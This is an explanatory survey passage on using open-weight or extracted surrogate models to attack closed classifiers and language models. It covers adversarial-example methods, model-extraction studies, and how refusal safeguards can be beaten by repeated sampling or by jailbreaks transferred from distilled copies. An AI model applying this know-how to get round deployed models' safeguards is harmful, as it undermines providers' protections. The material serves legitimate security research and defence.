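# Open-weight surrogate models in attacks on closed AI models

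## Closed targets, open surrogates and what an attacker can see

Companies that sell access to machine-learning models often keep the models' weights private. The weights are the parameters that turn an input, such as a photograph or a question, into an output. Customers of these closed models send inputs to an interface on the company's servers and get outputs back. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download them, run the model and read every intermediate number it computes.

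Keeping a model's weights private blocks the most direct ways of attacking it, but an attacker can still work on a different model that behaves similarly. The closed model is called the target, and the similar model is called the surrogate, or the "substitute" in older papers. The attacker obtains a surrogate, attacks it with full access to its weights, and tries the result on the target. If the target fails too, the attack has transferred.

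Researchers worked this scheme out on image classifiers, models that sort pictures into classes. There the attacker prepares an adversarial example, an image altered on purpose, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier picks the wrong class. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of attacks on closed models, has the scheme in one line. Write $f$ for the target, $f'$ for the surrogate, $x$ for the original image, $y$ for its correct class, and $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss, a number that grows as a model's output moves away from $y$. The attacker computes

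$$x^* = x + \delta, \qquad \delta = \arg\max_{\|z\|_p \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(f'(x+z),\, y).$$

Here $z$ runs over the candidate alterations, $\|z\|_p$ measures their size and $\epsilon$ caps it, so $\delta$ is the permitted alteration that most degrades the surrogate's performance. The formula does not include the target $f$, which is involved only once the attacker submits $x^*$. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) explicitly does not allow the attacker to query the target while preparing the attack.

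### The decision boundary

A two-class classifier can compute a score $g(x)$ for an input $x$ and answer "A" when the score is positive and "B" when it is negative. Its decision boundary is the set of inputs where $g(x) = 0$ and the answer flips. With more classes, the boundary lies wherever the two highest-scoring classes tie. An adversarial example is made by changing an input $x$ slightly so that it crosses this boundary. For the change to transfer, the surrogate's and target's boundaries must be close enough near $x$ for the same change to cross both, though they can differ elsewhere.

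For a language model with safeguards, the decision of interest is whether it answers a request or refuses. Here the definition needs more care, because a language model usually draws its reply at random, word by word, from the probabilities it computes. The same prompt can bring a refusal now and an answer a minute later. What belongs to the prompt is a probability of refusal,

$$r(x) = \sum_{a \in R} P(a \mid x),$$

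where $P(a \mid x)$ is the probability that the model produces reply $a$ to prompt $x$, and $R$ is the set of replies that count as refusals. The boundary is then the place where $r(x)$ passes some threshold, for instance one half. Somebody has to decide which replies belong in $R$, and half-answers make that arguable. Prompts also come in whole words, so no prompt need sit exactly on the boundary. It runs between neighbouring prompts.

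A prompt that the model usually refuses can still get an answer if an attacker repeats it. If the model refuses a prompt 95% of the time, the chance of at least one answer in twenty independent tries is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. A study's transfer rate for a language model therefore means little without knowing how many tries each prompt got. If the service turns the randomness off, the boundary between refused and answered prompts becomes sharp again.

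### What the interface reveals

Attacks differ mostly in what they need to see. From most to least revealing:

| What the attacker sees | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Weights | Exact gradients, and unlimited trials that the owner never observes |
| Scores for every class | A numerical estimate of the gradient, from many queries |
| Scores or log-probabilities for the top few options | The same graded signal, but only for options that make the list |
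| A label | Which side of the boundary an input falls on |
| Text only | One random draw, which the attacker must interpret and repeat |

The first row is white-box access, and the others are degrees of black-box access. In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) sorted 164 published attacks on image classifiers, partly by the kinds of access in the three middle rows. They regard the short list of top scores as the usual commercial case. Google's Cloud Vision service draws on tens of thousands of labels, and an honest customer has little use for a score on each. They also describe an attacker who gets no feedback at all, such as a malware author who cannot query the victim's detection system before releasing the program, though that attacker can still use a surrogate.

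In the lower rows, the attacker learns less about how near an input is to the boundary. An attacker who sees a score fall from 0.9 to 0.7 knows that an alteration is working before the label changes, while one who sees only labels has to wait for the change. If the interface returns only text, even that change is noisy. Estimating a refusal probability near one half from 100 replies gives a standard error of five percentage points, so the attacker can't distinguish a small improvement from noise. Log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to possible next words, can reveal such a shift in a single call, at least for the words that the interface covers.

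However, more information does not always make an attack stronger in practice. Suya's group allowed each attack 100,000 queries to push images into a chosen wrong class, with only the top score visible. Their own attack, which used that score, beat the previous best of its kind but mostly lost to an older attack that reads only the label. Attackers can always ignore a score, so the result shows only that, as of 2023, nobody had found a good way to use a partial list of scores. A model's owner would be unwise to count that as protection.

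### What the weights buy: gradients

Developers train a neural network by computing how the loss changes with each weight and then adjusting the weights to reduce it. An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and computes how the loss changes with each part of the input. The result is the gradient $\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $J$ for the loss. For an image, the gradient has one number per pixel value, giving how fast the loss rises as that value increases. Backpropagation, the standard training algorithm, computes the whole gradient in one backward pass through the network, but this requires the weights.

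Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into an attack with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

$$x^{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1, −1 or 0. Each pixel value therefore moves by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss, or stays the same if its entry is 0. In tests on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, with $\epsilon = 0.25$ on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a simple one-layer classifier got 99.9% of the test images wrong, and a deeper network got 89.4% wrong. A change of this size is visible, but people can still read the digits.

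Goodfellow and his co-authors explain why such a crude step works by starting from a linear model, whose score is $w^\top x$, a weighted sum of the pixel values. Adding an alteration $\eta$ changes the score by $w^\top \eta$. If every pixel moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its own weight's sign, the changes add up and the score grows by $\epsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of pixels and $m$ is the average size of a weight. An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so at $\epsilon = 0.25$ the score moves by $196m$. If a coin flip decided each pixel's direction instead, the changes would mostly cancel, and with weights of similar size the typical total would be $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$, or only $7m$. Knowing the right signs therefore multiplies the effect by 28, and this factor grows with the square root of the number of pixels. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and his co-authors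 argue that they are close enough to linear for the step to work.

Close enough has limits. The gradient at $x$ describes the loss near $x$, and a single large stride can overshoot the region where it holds. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) introduced the obvious repair, many small steps with a fresh gradient at each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated the repeated version as projected gradient descent (PGD) and made it the standard test of robustness:

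$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{B(x,\epsilon)}\Big(x_t + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{x_t} J(\theta, x_t, y)\big)\Big).$$

The index $t$ counts the steps, $x_t$ is the image after $t$ steps, and $\alpha$ is the step size. $B(x,\epsilon)$ is the set of images in which every pixel value is within $\epsilon$ of its original value. If a step leaves this set, the projection $\Pi$ brings the image back into it, which for this kind of limit means clipping each pixel value to the range from $x_i - \epsilon$ to $x_i + \epsilon$. The attacker can start at $x$ or at a random point in the set.

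When Mądry's group restarted the attack 100,000 times on each of several images, the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured from this that no attack using gradients alone would do much better. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes the attack as arguably the most widely used and powerful of its class.

The same experiments give a rough measure of how much weaker an attack is without the target's weights. The target was a classifier of small photographs (the CIFAR-10 set) that the group had hardened by training it on attacked images. It classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. Seven steps of PGD on its own weights cut that to 50.0%. When the group prepared the attack on an independently trained copy of the same hardened network, accuracy fell only to 64.2%. Attacks prepared on a copy trained on ordinary images alone had almost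 no effect, leaving accuracy at 86.0%. All of these networks shared an architecture and a dataset, which an attacker facing a commercial model can't usually arrange. The exact gaps won't carry over to other models, since this was one hardened target from 2017, but the choice of surrogate clearly mattered at least as much as the attack run on it.

Gradients are harder to use on text. A language model converts words into lists of numbers, and the gradient is calculated with respect to those numbers, but a slightly changed list doesn't correspond to any word. An attacker can therefore use the gradient only to choose which changes to a prompt are worth testing.

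### Attacks that query the target directly

An attacker can also do without a surrogate and probe the target itself. If the interface returns scores, the attacker can rebuild the gradient numerically by changing one pixel value by a small amount $h$ and seeing how the loss moves:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{J(x + h e_i) - J(x)}{h},$$

where $e_i$ is the change that affects the $i$-th value only. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, count the calls. A colour image of 200 × 200 pixels has 120,000 values, so one gradient takes 120,001 queries. White-box access yields it in one forward and one backward pass. An attacker who wanted forty steps of PGD this way would need about 4.8 million queries for a single image.

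Later attacks need far fewer queries than this naive method. According to Suya's survey, some attacks with access to every class score find many adversarial examples in fewer than 100 queries each, if any wrong class counts as success.

If the interface returns only a label, an attacker has no slope to measure. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) describes the Boundary Attack, which works from labels alone. It starts from any image that the target already misclassifies and takes random steps along the decision boundary towards the original image, keeping a step only if the target still gets the image wrong. On one standard network, the attack took about 1.2 million predictions to settle. The alterations it found were about as small as those from an efficient gradient attack, which needed 7 forward and 37 backward passes. An attacker who stops once the change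 is hard to see needs far fewer predictions. In one example, the altered picture looked like the intended animal after roughly 10,000.

Query attacks measure the real target, so they don't depend on a surrogate's decision boundary matching the target's. But they take money and time, and the target's owner can notice thousands of near-identical images arriving from one account. In a surrogate attack, the attacker searches offline, where the owner can't see it.

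Many attacks combine a surrogate with queries to the target. *Learning Black-Box Attackers with Transferable Priors and Query Feedback* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that uses a surrogate to suggest promising changes to an image, tests them on the target, and uses the target's scores to make the surrogate more like the target. This cut the number of queries significantly while the success rate stayed close to 100% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

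### Where surrogates come from, and what copying is for

The attacker can take a ready-made surrogate or train one on the target's answers. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) brought training to prominence with an attack that needed only labels from the target. Ready-made surrogates became a serious option only as developers began releasing strong models for reasons unrelated to attacks.

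Sceptics of surrogate attacks mostly object to the difficulty of training the surrogate. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) treats query attacks as the more realistic threat, and lists the computation needed to build surrogates for complicated targets among the drawbacks of surrogate attacks. Mucsányi's textbook goes further and estimates that only a handful of companies could build a stand-in for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Both objections are fair when an attacker has to train a copy from scratch, but they are much weaker when the attacker can download an open-weight model that someone else has trained. That attacker does, however, have to accept however much or little the downloaded model resembles the target.

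People also copy models for different reasons, and the reason determines what counts as a good copy. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, distinguish theft from reconnaissance. A thief wants the capability without the expense of developing it, and so cares about accuracy, the probability that the copy gives the right answer:

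$$\Pr_{(x,y)}\big[\arg\max f'(x) = y\big].$$

Someone doing reconnaissance wants a model on which to prepare attacks, and so cares about fidelity, the probability that the copy gives the target's answer, right or wrong:

$$\Pr_{x}\big[\arg\max f'(x) = \arg\max f(x)\big].$$

In both formulas, $\arg\max$ picks the class with the highest score. If the target is right on 90 of 100 inputs, a copy that gets all 100 right has 100% accuracy but 90% fidelity. A copy that matches the target on every input, including its ten mistakes, has 90% accuracy and 100% fidelity, and is better for rehearsing an attack. A company that trains a language model on a rival's outputs without permission (adversarial distillation) may want only the rival's coding skill, whereas an attacker wants a model that refuses and complies with the same requests as the target.

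Fidelity also depends on which inputs go into the average. Jagielski and his co-authors point out that an attacker preparing adversarial examples would care about agreement on altered inputs. Two models can agree on nearly every ordinary photograph but disagree on slightly altered ones, where the attack has to work.

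## Surrogates trained on the target's answers

An attacker who sees a simple classifier's scores can reach perfect fidelity on every input, altered or not, by solving a few equations. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, started with logistic regression, a widely used two-class model:

$$f(x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + \beta), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

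The model multiplies each of its $d$ inputs by a weight and adds up the results together with a constant $\beta$. The function $\sigma$ then squeezes the total into a probability $p$ of class "A". Anyone who sees $p$ can undo the squeezing:

$$w \cdot x + \beta = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The attacker chooses $x$ and receives $p$, so each query gives one linear equation in the $d$ weights and $\beta$. Finding these $d+1$ unknowns takes $d+1$ queries, chosen so that no equation follows from the others.

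With $d = 2$, three queries are enough:

| Query $(x_1, x_2)$ | Probability of "A" | $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 | $\beta = 0.5$ |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 | $w_1 + \beta = 2.5$ |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 | $w_2 + \beta = -0.5$ |

The solution is $w_1 = 2$, $w_2 = -1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, so the decision boundary is the line $2x_1 - x_2 + 0.5 = 0$. If the interface had returned only labels, the attacker would have received A, A and B, and infinitely many lines separate the first two points from the third.

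Tramèr's group ran this attack on logistic regressions trained on public and synthetic datasets. The copies matched their targets on every input tested, after 41 queries on average and 113 at most. At Google's 2016 prices, that cost less than ten US cents. The number of queries depends only on the number of input features, so a larger training set doesn't make a model harder to copy.

The equations for a neural network are not linear, and no formula solves them. The attacker instead starts with a copy that has random weights and trains it on the target's answers, adjusting the weights until the copy's scores match the target's. Tramèr and his co-authors tried this on a small network with 2,225 weights. After 1,112 queries, the copy agreed with the target on 98.17% of ordinary test inputs, but on only 94.32% of inputs drawn evenly from the whole input space. After 11,125 queries, both figures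 were above 99.9%. Attacks that used only labels also passed 99% agreement on several kinds of model, but needed up to 100 times as many queries.

The same paper has an early example of copying a model to prepare another attack. The aim was to reconstruct the faces of 40 people from a model that recognised them. Doing this by querying the target directly would have taken about 800,000 queries. The group instead used 41,216 queries to make a copy and did the rest offline, and the reconstructed faces looked the same as those from the real model. The copy's probabilities were off by only about 0.001, though it was not exact because its 412,160 unknown weights far outnumbered the equations available.

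### Training on labels alone

The attack of Papernot and colleagues gets by with labels, and the attacker needs no large dataset. It goes round a loop:

1. The attacker collects a small set of seed inputs of the right general kind, for instance ten images of each digit.
2. The attacker submits each input to the target and records the label.
3. The attacker trains a surrogate on these pairs. Its architecture need only suit the type of input.
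4. The attacker uses the surrogate to generate new inputs, adds them to the set and returns to step 2.

For seeds, Papernot's group at one point wrote a hundred digits by hand on a laptop trackpad. They had also tried random noise for the extra inputs, but surrogates trained that way did not learn, probably because noise looks nothing like what the target was built for. Step 4 replaces noise with what the paper calls Jacobian-based dataset augmentation:

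$$S_{\rho+1} = S_\rho \cup \big\{\, x + \lambda \,\operatorname{sign}\big(J_F(x)[\tilde{O}(x)]\big) : x \in S_\rho \,\big\}.$$

$S_\rho$ is the set of inputs after $\rho$ rounds, $F$ is the surrogate and $\tilde{O}(x)$ is the label that the target gave to $x$. The Jacobian $J_F(x)$ has one row for each class and one column for each pixel, and each entry is how fast the surrogate's score for that class changes as that pixel changes. The attacker takes the row for the target's label and moves every pixel by $\lambda$ in whichever direction raises that score. The fast gradient sign method uses the same calculation, but here it is used to choose the next queries. The output changes quickly along these directions, so a few labels there reveal a lot about how it varies.

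Each image in the set produces one new image, so the set doubles every round, and a hundred seeds become 6,400 images after six rounds. The attacker keeps the old labels, so the total number of queries equals the size of the final set. Ten rounds would take 102,400 queries, which is expensive and easy to notice. The group therefore tried augmenting only 400 randomly chosen images per round after the third, which reduced the total for ten rounds to $100 \times 2^3 + 400 \times 7 = 3{,}600$ queries. The group also reversed the sign of $\lambda$ every few rounds, which made the surrogates match the target more closely. After nine rounds, a neural-network surrogate gave the target's label on 89% of test images with the reversal and 78% without it.

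The commercial tests are now history, but they made the attack's reputation. The group uploaded the MNIST digits to three services, which trained classifiers automatically and kept the details hidden. Against the classifier from MetaMind, an online deep-learning service, 84.24% of the altered images succeeded when the surrogate had grown from 150 real test images, and 78.72% when it had grown from the trackpad digits. The results for Amazon and Google, with surrogates of two types, were:

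| Queries used in training | Amazon, neural network | Amazon, logistic regression | Google, neural network | Google, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000, with both refinements | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

The denominator is all 10,000 altered test images, including those that didn't fool the surrogate and those that the target had misclassified before they were altered (about 5% for MetaMind and 8% for the other two). The alterations were also large ($\epsilon = 0.3$). Still, 800 labels were enough to make a commercial classifier misclassify most of the images on an easy task. With that many labels, the plain logistic regression was the better surrogate for Amazon because Amazon's model was also a logistic regression, according to its documentation.

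### Agreement near the boundary

These surrogates were poor substitutes for the target at reading digits. The one whose training data was built up from trackpad digits classified only 67% of the test images correctly, and the other 81%, compared with about 95% for the MetaMind classifier. They still worked well for preparing attacks, because the augmentation uses its queries to learn where the target's answers change.

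When Papernot's group compared nine surrogate architectures on digits, the more accurate surrogates tended to transfer better. The most accurate had the highest transfer rate, 75.74%, and the three least accurate had the three lowest, between 43% and 55%. The correlation between accuracy and transfer rate works out at about 0.88 across all nine, and about 0.81 without the surrogate that shared the target's architecture. The group nevertheless concluded that a surrogate's accuracy has no strong correlation with transfer, after testing three surrogates against a traffic sign classifier. The least accurate of those, at 60%, transferred as well as or better than the other two, at 71%.

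Jagielski and colleagues distinguish a surrogate's accuracy, which is how often it gives the correct label, from its fidelity, which is how often it agrees with the target. A good digit classifier labels nearly every ordinary test image correctly, so when the target is one, a surrogate's accuracy on those images nearly equals its fidelity. Accuracy can then be used to estimate fidelity, but only on unaltered images.

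Training alone never quite reaches perfect fidelity. Jagielski and his co-authors found that the randomness in how a graphics processor orders its arithmetic is enough to stop two training runs from producing identical models. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study in which the attacker had all of the target's training data and settings, and the best copy still reached only 93.4% fidelity. Jagielski's group also solved for the weights directly, as with the equations above, and that copy agreed with the target on every test sample and every transferred adversarial example, but scaling the method to larger networks remained an open problem. The imperfect fidelity of trained copies hardly matters for attacks, because surrogates with 80 to 90% agreement were already transferring most of their adversarial examples.

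### A smooth stand-in for a target without gradients

A trained surrogate can also supply gradients that the target lacks. Papernot's group copied a decision tree, which sorts inputs by a series of yes-or-no tests and so has no gradient to follow. Their basic surrogate matched the tree on only 63% of test images, compared with 78 to 82% for other types of target. They suspected that the tree's abrupt changes in output caused the lower match rate.

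Coutinho, Vargas and colleagues (2026), in *Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks*, measured how effective such a surrogate is. Their main target, WiSARD, has no numerical weights. It compares each pixel with a few brightness thresholds to turn the image into a string of bits, then looks up groups of these bits in memory tables that record the patterns seen in training. It chooses the class whose tables match the most groups. A change that crosses no threshold has no effect on the output, so a gradient attack on WiSARD itself has no useful gradient to follow.

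The group trained an ordinary neural network, with two hidden layers of 256 units, to reproduce WiSARD's scores on MNIST. They then ran four gradient attacks on this surrogate with $\epsilon = 0.15$. The attacks fooled the surrogate on 89 to 95% of the images that WiSARD classified correctly. Of the images that fooled the surrogate, between 3.87% and 39.68% also fooled WiSARD. These percentages leave out attacks that failed on the surrogate, which makes the attacks look more successful than Papernot's measure would. As a share of all the images that WiSARD originally classified correctly, the success rates range from about 3.5% to about 37%.

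Most of that spread comes from the number of thresholds. The four attacks transferred at 4 to 9% with one threshold per pixel and at 24 to 40% with six. About 81% of the pixels in MNIST test images are pure black. WiSARD's thresholds are evenly spaced, so with $b$ of them the lowest is at $1/(b+1)$. A black pixel that can brighten by at most 0.15 reaches it only when $b$ is 6 or more, since $1/7 \approx 0.143$. The surrogate has no thresholds, and its scores respond to slight changes in black pixels, so the attack makes many changes that have no effect on WiSARD.

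A query attack designed around the thresholds did better, succeeding on 62 to 95% of 200 images. It nudged single pixels just across a threshold and tracked WiSARD's scores. The two attacks limited the size of changes differently, so their success rates are not strictly comparable, but an attacker who could see scores would have little reason to prefer the surrogate here.

For some images, Coutinho and his co-authors can also prove that no attack exists. They count the groups of bits, $q$, that a change of the permitted size could affect. Each affected group can take at most one point from the winning class and give at most one to a rival. If the winning class leads by more than $2q$ points, no permitted change can overturn its lead, so even a surrogate with perfect fidelity would not help an attacker.

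### What Contract and Conquer proves

*Contract And Conquer* (Chistyakova and Pautov, 2026) presents an attack on closed image classifiers that, under certain assumptions, is guaranteed to find an adversarial example within a fixed number of rounds.

The method builds a fresh surrogate for every image $x$ it attacks. In the main tests, it draws 10,000 images at random from a held-out collection, keeps the 299 closest to $x$, and queries the target for their labels. It trains a small network on these images and $x$, so the surrogate needs to resemble the target only near $x$. Then it searches for an adversarial example on the surrogate, changing no pixel by more than $\delta$, and tests the result on the target. If the attempt fails, the method adds the failed image to the training set with the target's label, retrains, and searches again in a smaller region around that image. A contraction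 factor $t$, slightly below 1, sets how fast the region shrinks.

The guarantee has three assumptions:

- In every round, the attack on the surrogate finds an adversarial example inside the current region.
- Every retrained surrogate gives the target's label on all the images queried so far, and its top score beats the next by more than $2\varepsilon$.
- One number $\gamma$ limits how steeply the scores of any of the surrogates can change.

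Under these assumptions the method succeeds by the time the number of completed rounds, $n-1$, satisfies

$$t^{\,n-1} \le \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta\gamma}.$$

In the proof, two successive attempts, $z_{j-1}$ and $z_j$, lie at most $t^{\,j-1}\delta$ apart because the region shrinks each time. Once that distance is below $\varepsilon/\gamma$, no score of the surrogate can change by as much as $\varepsilon$ between the two images, so the surrogate must put both in the same class. The surrogate gives $z_{j-1}$ the same label as the target does, by the second assumption, and misclassifies $z_j$, by the first. The target's label for $z_{j-1}$ is therefore wrong too, so the earlier attempt had already fooled the target.

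The lemma establishes that either the target mislabels an attempt within $n-1$ rounds or one of the assumptions fails. Suppose that the target has no adversarial example within $\delta$ of $x$, as with the images that Coutinho's group certified. The target then labels every attempt correctly, and each surrogate learns the correct label with a safe margin at the point around which the next search takes place. Eventually the search region is so small that a surrogate of limited steepness has no wrong answers left in it, so the first assumption fails and the guarantee no longer holds. Chistyakova and Pautov reasonably call the assumptions about training and attacking the surrogate practically verifiable, but an attacker can verify them only by running the attack.

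The number of rounds can also be large. The experiments used $\delta = 0.125$ and $t = 0.99$. If, for illustration, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and $\gamma$ is 10, the bound is about 250 rounds, each with a newly trained surrogate. In the ImageNet tests, the method used 300 of its 500 queries per image on the initial training set, so with these values it would have run out of queries before the guarantee took effect. A steeper surrogate raises the bound further.

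The method still works well as an ordinary attack. With access only to labels, it fooled a standard ImageNet classifier on all 100 test images, using an average of 488 queries. Three rival query attacks also succeeded on every image, but they needed larger changes. The method's largest change to any pixel averaged 0.153, against 0.180 for the best rival. Because 0.153 exceeds the stated search radius of 0.125, at least some of these images must lie outside the region the proof covers. When class scores were visible, the method also fooled a vision transformer, a newer type of image model, on all 100 images, while the two rivals succeeded on 26 and 79. A few hundred answers near one image can evidently train a useful surrogate, whether or not the theorem applies.

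### Language models: recovering the last layer

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, list several reasons why methods that exactly recover small networks do not work on commercial language models. These models take words as input, so an attacker cannot change the input by tiny amounts. They are also much larger, contain components that the recovery equations do not cover, and have interfaces that round the scores. But their last layer is only a matrix multiplication, and the group recovered it from several of OpenAI's models.

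A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a prompt $p$ it computes a list of $h$ numbers, $g(p)$, and turns this into one score for each of the $l$ tokens in its vocabulary by multiplying with a table of weights $W$:

$$z(p) = W\, g(p).$$

The hidden width $h$ is much smaller than $l$. For example, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, an open-weight model in the paper, has a hidden width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000.

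An attacker can use this mismatch to find the width. In a model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of five tokens, each prompt yields five scores, but they always have the form $a u + b v$, where $u$ and $v$ are the two fixed columns of $W$ and only $a$ and $b$ depend on the prompt. Two prompts generally give the attacker two independent lists of scores, and every later list is then a weighted sum of those two. For a real model, the attacker sends $n$ prompts and puts the resulting lists side by side in a matrix $Q$. Since $Q = W H$, where the columns of $H$ are the hidden lists $g(p_1), \dots, g(p_n)$, the rank of $Q$ (its number of independent columns) cannot exceed the width $h$. It equals $h$ once the attacker has sent enough varied prompts, unless $W$ has redundant columns.

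Rounding errors make the count harder to read because they make every list look slightly independent of the others. Carlini's group therefore computed the singular values of $Q$, which measure how much each independent direction contributes, and looked for a sudden drop. On an open-weight model with a known width of 2,048, the drop came at 2,047. The same calculation also yields $WG$, the last layer $W$ multiplied by an unknown $h \times h$ matrix $G$. This method cannot recover $W$ itself, because a model with $WG$ as its last layer and correspondingly transformed hidden lists would return exactly the same scores.

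No commercial interface returned complete lists of scores. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for the top five tokens, but it also let customers raise the scores of tokens of their choice. By lifting different tokens into the top five, query after query, the group pieced together the full lists. They worked with OpenAI's permission, and OpenAI confirmed every width:

| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width (US dollars) | Cost of the whole last layer (US dollars) |
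|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | 1 | 4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | 2 | 12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 2 | 12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | 200 | 2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | 800 | 8,000 (estimate) |

To keep the weights secure, the group did not extract the last layers of the bottom three models. OpenAI and Google have since changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

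Even a complete last layer is a small part of a model. In the LLaMA model above, it holds 4,096 × 32,000 weights, or about 131 million, which is roughly 2% of the total. In the 65-billion-weight version, the share is about 0.4%. Carlini and his co-authors see no obvious way to go a layer deeper, because everything before the last layer is non-linear, and they expect no immediate practical consequences from the theft. The layer also cannot serve as a surrogate, because it turns hidden numbers into scores but cannot produce those hidden numbers from a prompt. An attacker therefore cannot use it to test whether the model would answer or refuse.

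### Language models: training on replies

An attacker who wants a working surrogate for a language model has to train one on the target's replies. *Leveraging Extracted Model Adversaries for Improved Black Box Attacks* (2020) describes doing this to a question-answering system built on BERT, an early language model that answered by marking a span of a given text. The copying went much worse on a version of the task in which a third of the questions have no answer in the text. Most of the randomly generated questions brought back no answer and were wasted, as Papernot's noise images had been. The copy scored only 57.9 out of 100 on the usual measure of overlap with the correct answers. The paper suggests that many more queries would have helped.

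Model Leeching, which Birch and colleagues published in 2023, applied the idea to a commercial chatbot. *Attack and defense techniques in large language models* (2025) divides it into four stages. The attacker designs prompts for one task, collects the target's replies, trains a local model on them, and looks for weaknesses in the local model that may carry over to the target. Birch's group copied ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo's ability to answer questions about a passage of text. They spent about $50 on queries, and their much smaller copy gave exactly the target's answer 73% of the time. Preparing attacks on the copy raised their success rate against ChatGPT by 11%.

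That is cheap, but the attacks concerned reading comprehension, not safeguards, and the method is poorly suited to studying safeguards. According to *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026), a benchmark that compares several extraction attacks, Model Leeching cleans each reply and trains the copy only on the answer it contains. The copy learns which phrase the target would pick from a paragraph, but it sees no examples of what the target refuses. Distillation on other kinds of replies can help jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) transfer better, but the training data has to contain the relevant behaviour.

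Plain distillation trains the student to reproduce the target's replies word for word. In LoRD (locality reinforced distillation), a method from Liang and colleagues (2025), the student also writes its own replies, and training favours some of these over others, using the target's reply as a guide. Liang's group argue that this suits chatbots better and needs fewer queries because it resembles the way developers tune chatbots on human preferences. They tested one task at a time, such as translation or summarisation. A student that comes close to a large model at summarising is not a copy of that model, and its agreement with the target on refusals would need a separate test.

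Newer attacks choose their queries more carefully. QEDKS, one of the attacks in the benchmark, starts from three seed questions and fills the rest of its 1,000-query budget with 498 variations on templates and 499 follow-up questions to the target's answers. This clearly resembles Papernot's loop, with follow-up questions in place of gradients. But 1,000 exchanges sample only a tiny part of what a general-purpose model can do, far less than the share of a classifier's behavior that 6,400 labels covered when the classifier only had to recognize the ten digits.

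These attacks achieve some success on such small budgets because they start with a model that already handles language. Model Leeching and QEDKS both fine-tune such a model on the target's replies. Most of the surrogate's behaviour still comes from its original training, and fine-tuning makes it more like the target only on the topics that the queries cover. How well it stands in for the target on other topics depends on how similar the two models were to begin with.

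## Ready-made surrogates and how their closeness is measured

An attacker who downloads an open-weight model has a capable surrogate before querying the target. But nobody trained that model to imitate the target, so any resemblance comes from choices the two developers happened to share, such as collecting similar text. How good the surrogate is also depends on what has to match. Two models may give the same answers, base their answers on the same parts of the prompt, or group prompts the same way in their internal representations. They can match in one of these respects and not in the others.

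Suppose a passage gives a bridge's opening year as 1932 in its first sentence and mentions the bridge's fiftieth anniversary, in 1982, in its last. The surrogate and the target both answer "true" when asked whether the bridge opened before 1940, but the surrogate relies on the first sentence and the target on the last. An attacker who tampers with the first sentence changes the surrogate's answer but not the target's. Comparing the models' answers to the original passage would not reveal this difference.

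### A score from two log-probabilities

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) measured how closely eleven language models match in each of these respects in *Surrogate Fidelity*. The group, which studies interpretability at Meta (trying to explain a model's behaviour from its inner workings), wanted to know when findings about an open model also hold for a closed one. They ran no attacks, so anything their figures imply for an attacker is an inference.

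The eleven models come from four families: four Llamas, four Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The group ran the Qwens and the smallest Llama on its own hardware and classed these five as open. It accessed the other six through APIs and treated them as closed, though three are larger Llamas with public weights. The Claude and GPT-5 families are missing because their APIs return no log-probabilities.

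The main test was BoolQ, a set of 3,270 questions that each come with a passage, to which the model answers "true" or "false". To compare more than the bare answers, the group used log-odds, which anyone can compute from two log-probabilities. As in the attack by Carlini's group, $g(x)$ is the model's list of hidden numbers, and the score for token $t$ is $w_t \cdot g(x)$, where $w_t$ is that token's row in the last layer. The model then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, which gives

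$$\log P(t \mid x) = w_t \cdot g(x) - C(x), \qquad C(x) = \log \sum_s e^{\,w_s \cdot g(x)}.$$

The sum in $C(x)$ runs over the whole vocabulary, so a customer who sees only a few log-probabilities cannot work it out. But $C(x)$ is the same for every token, and it cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from another:

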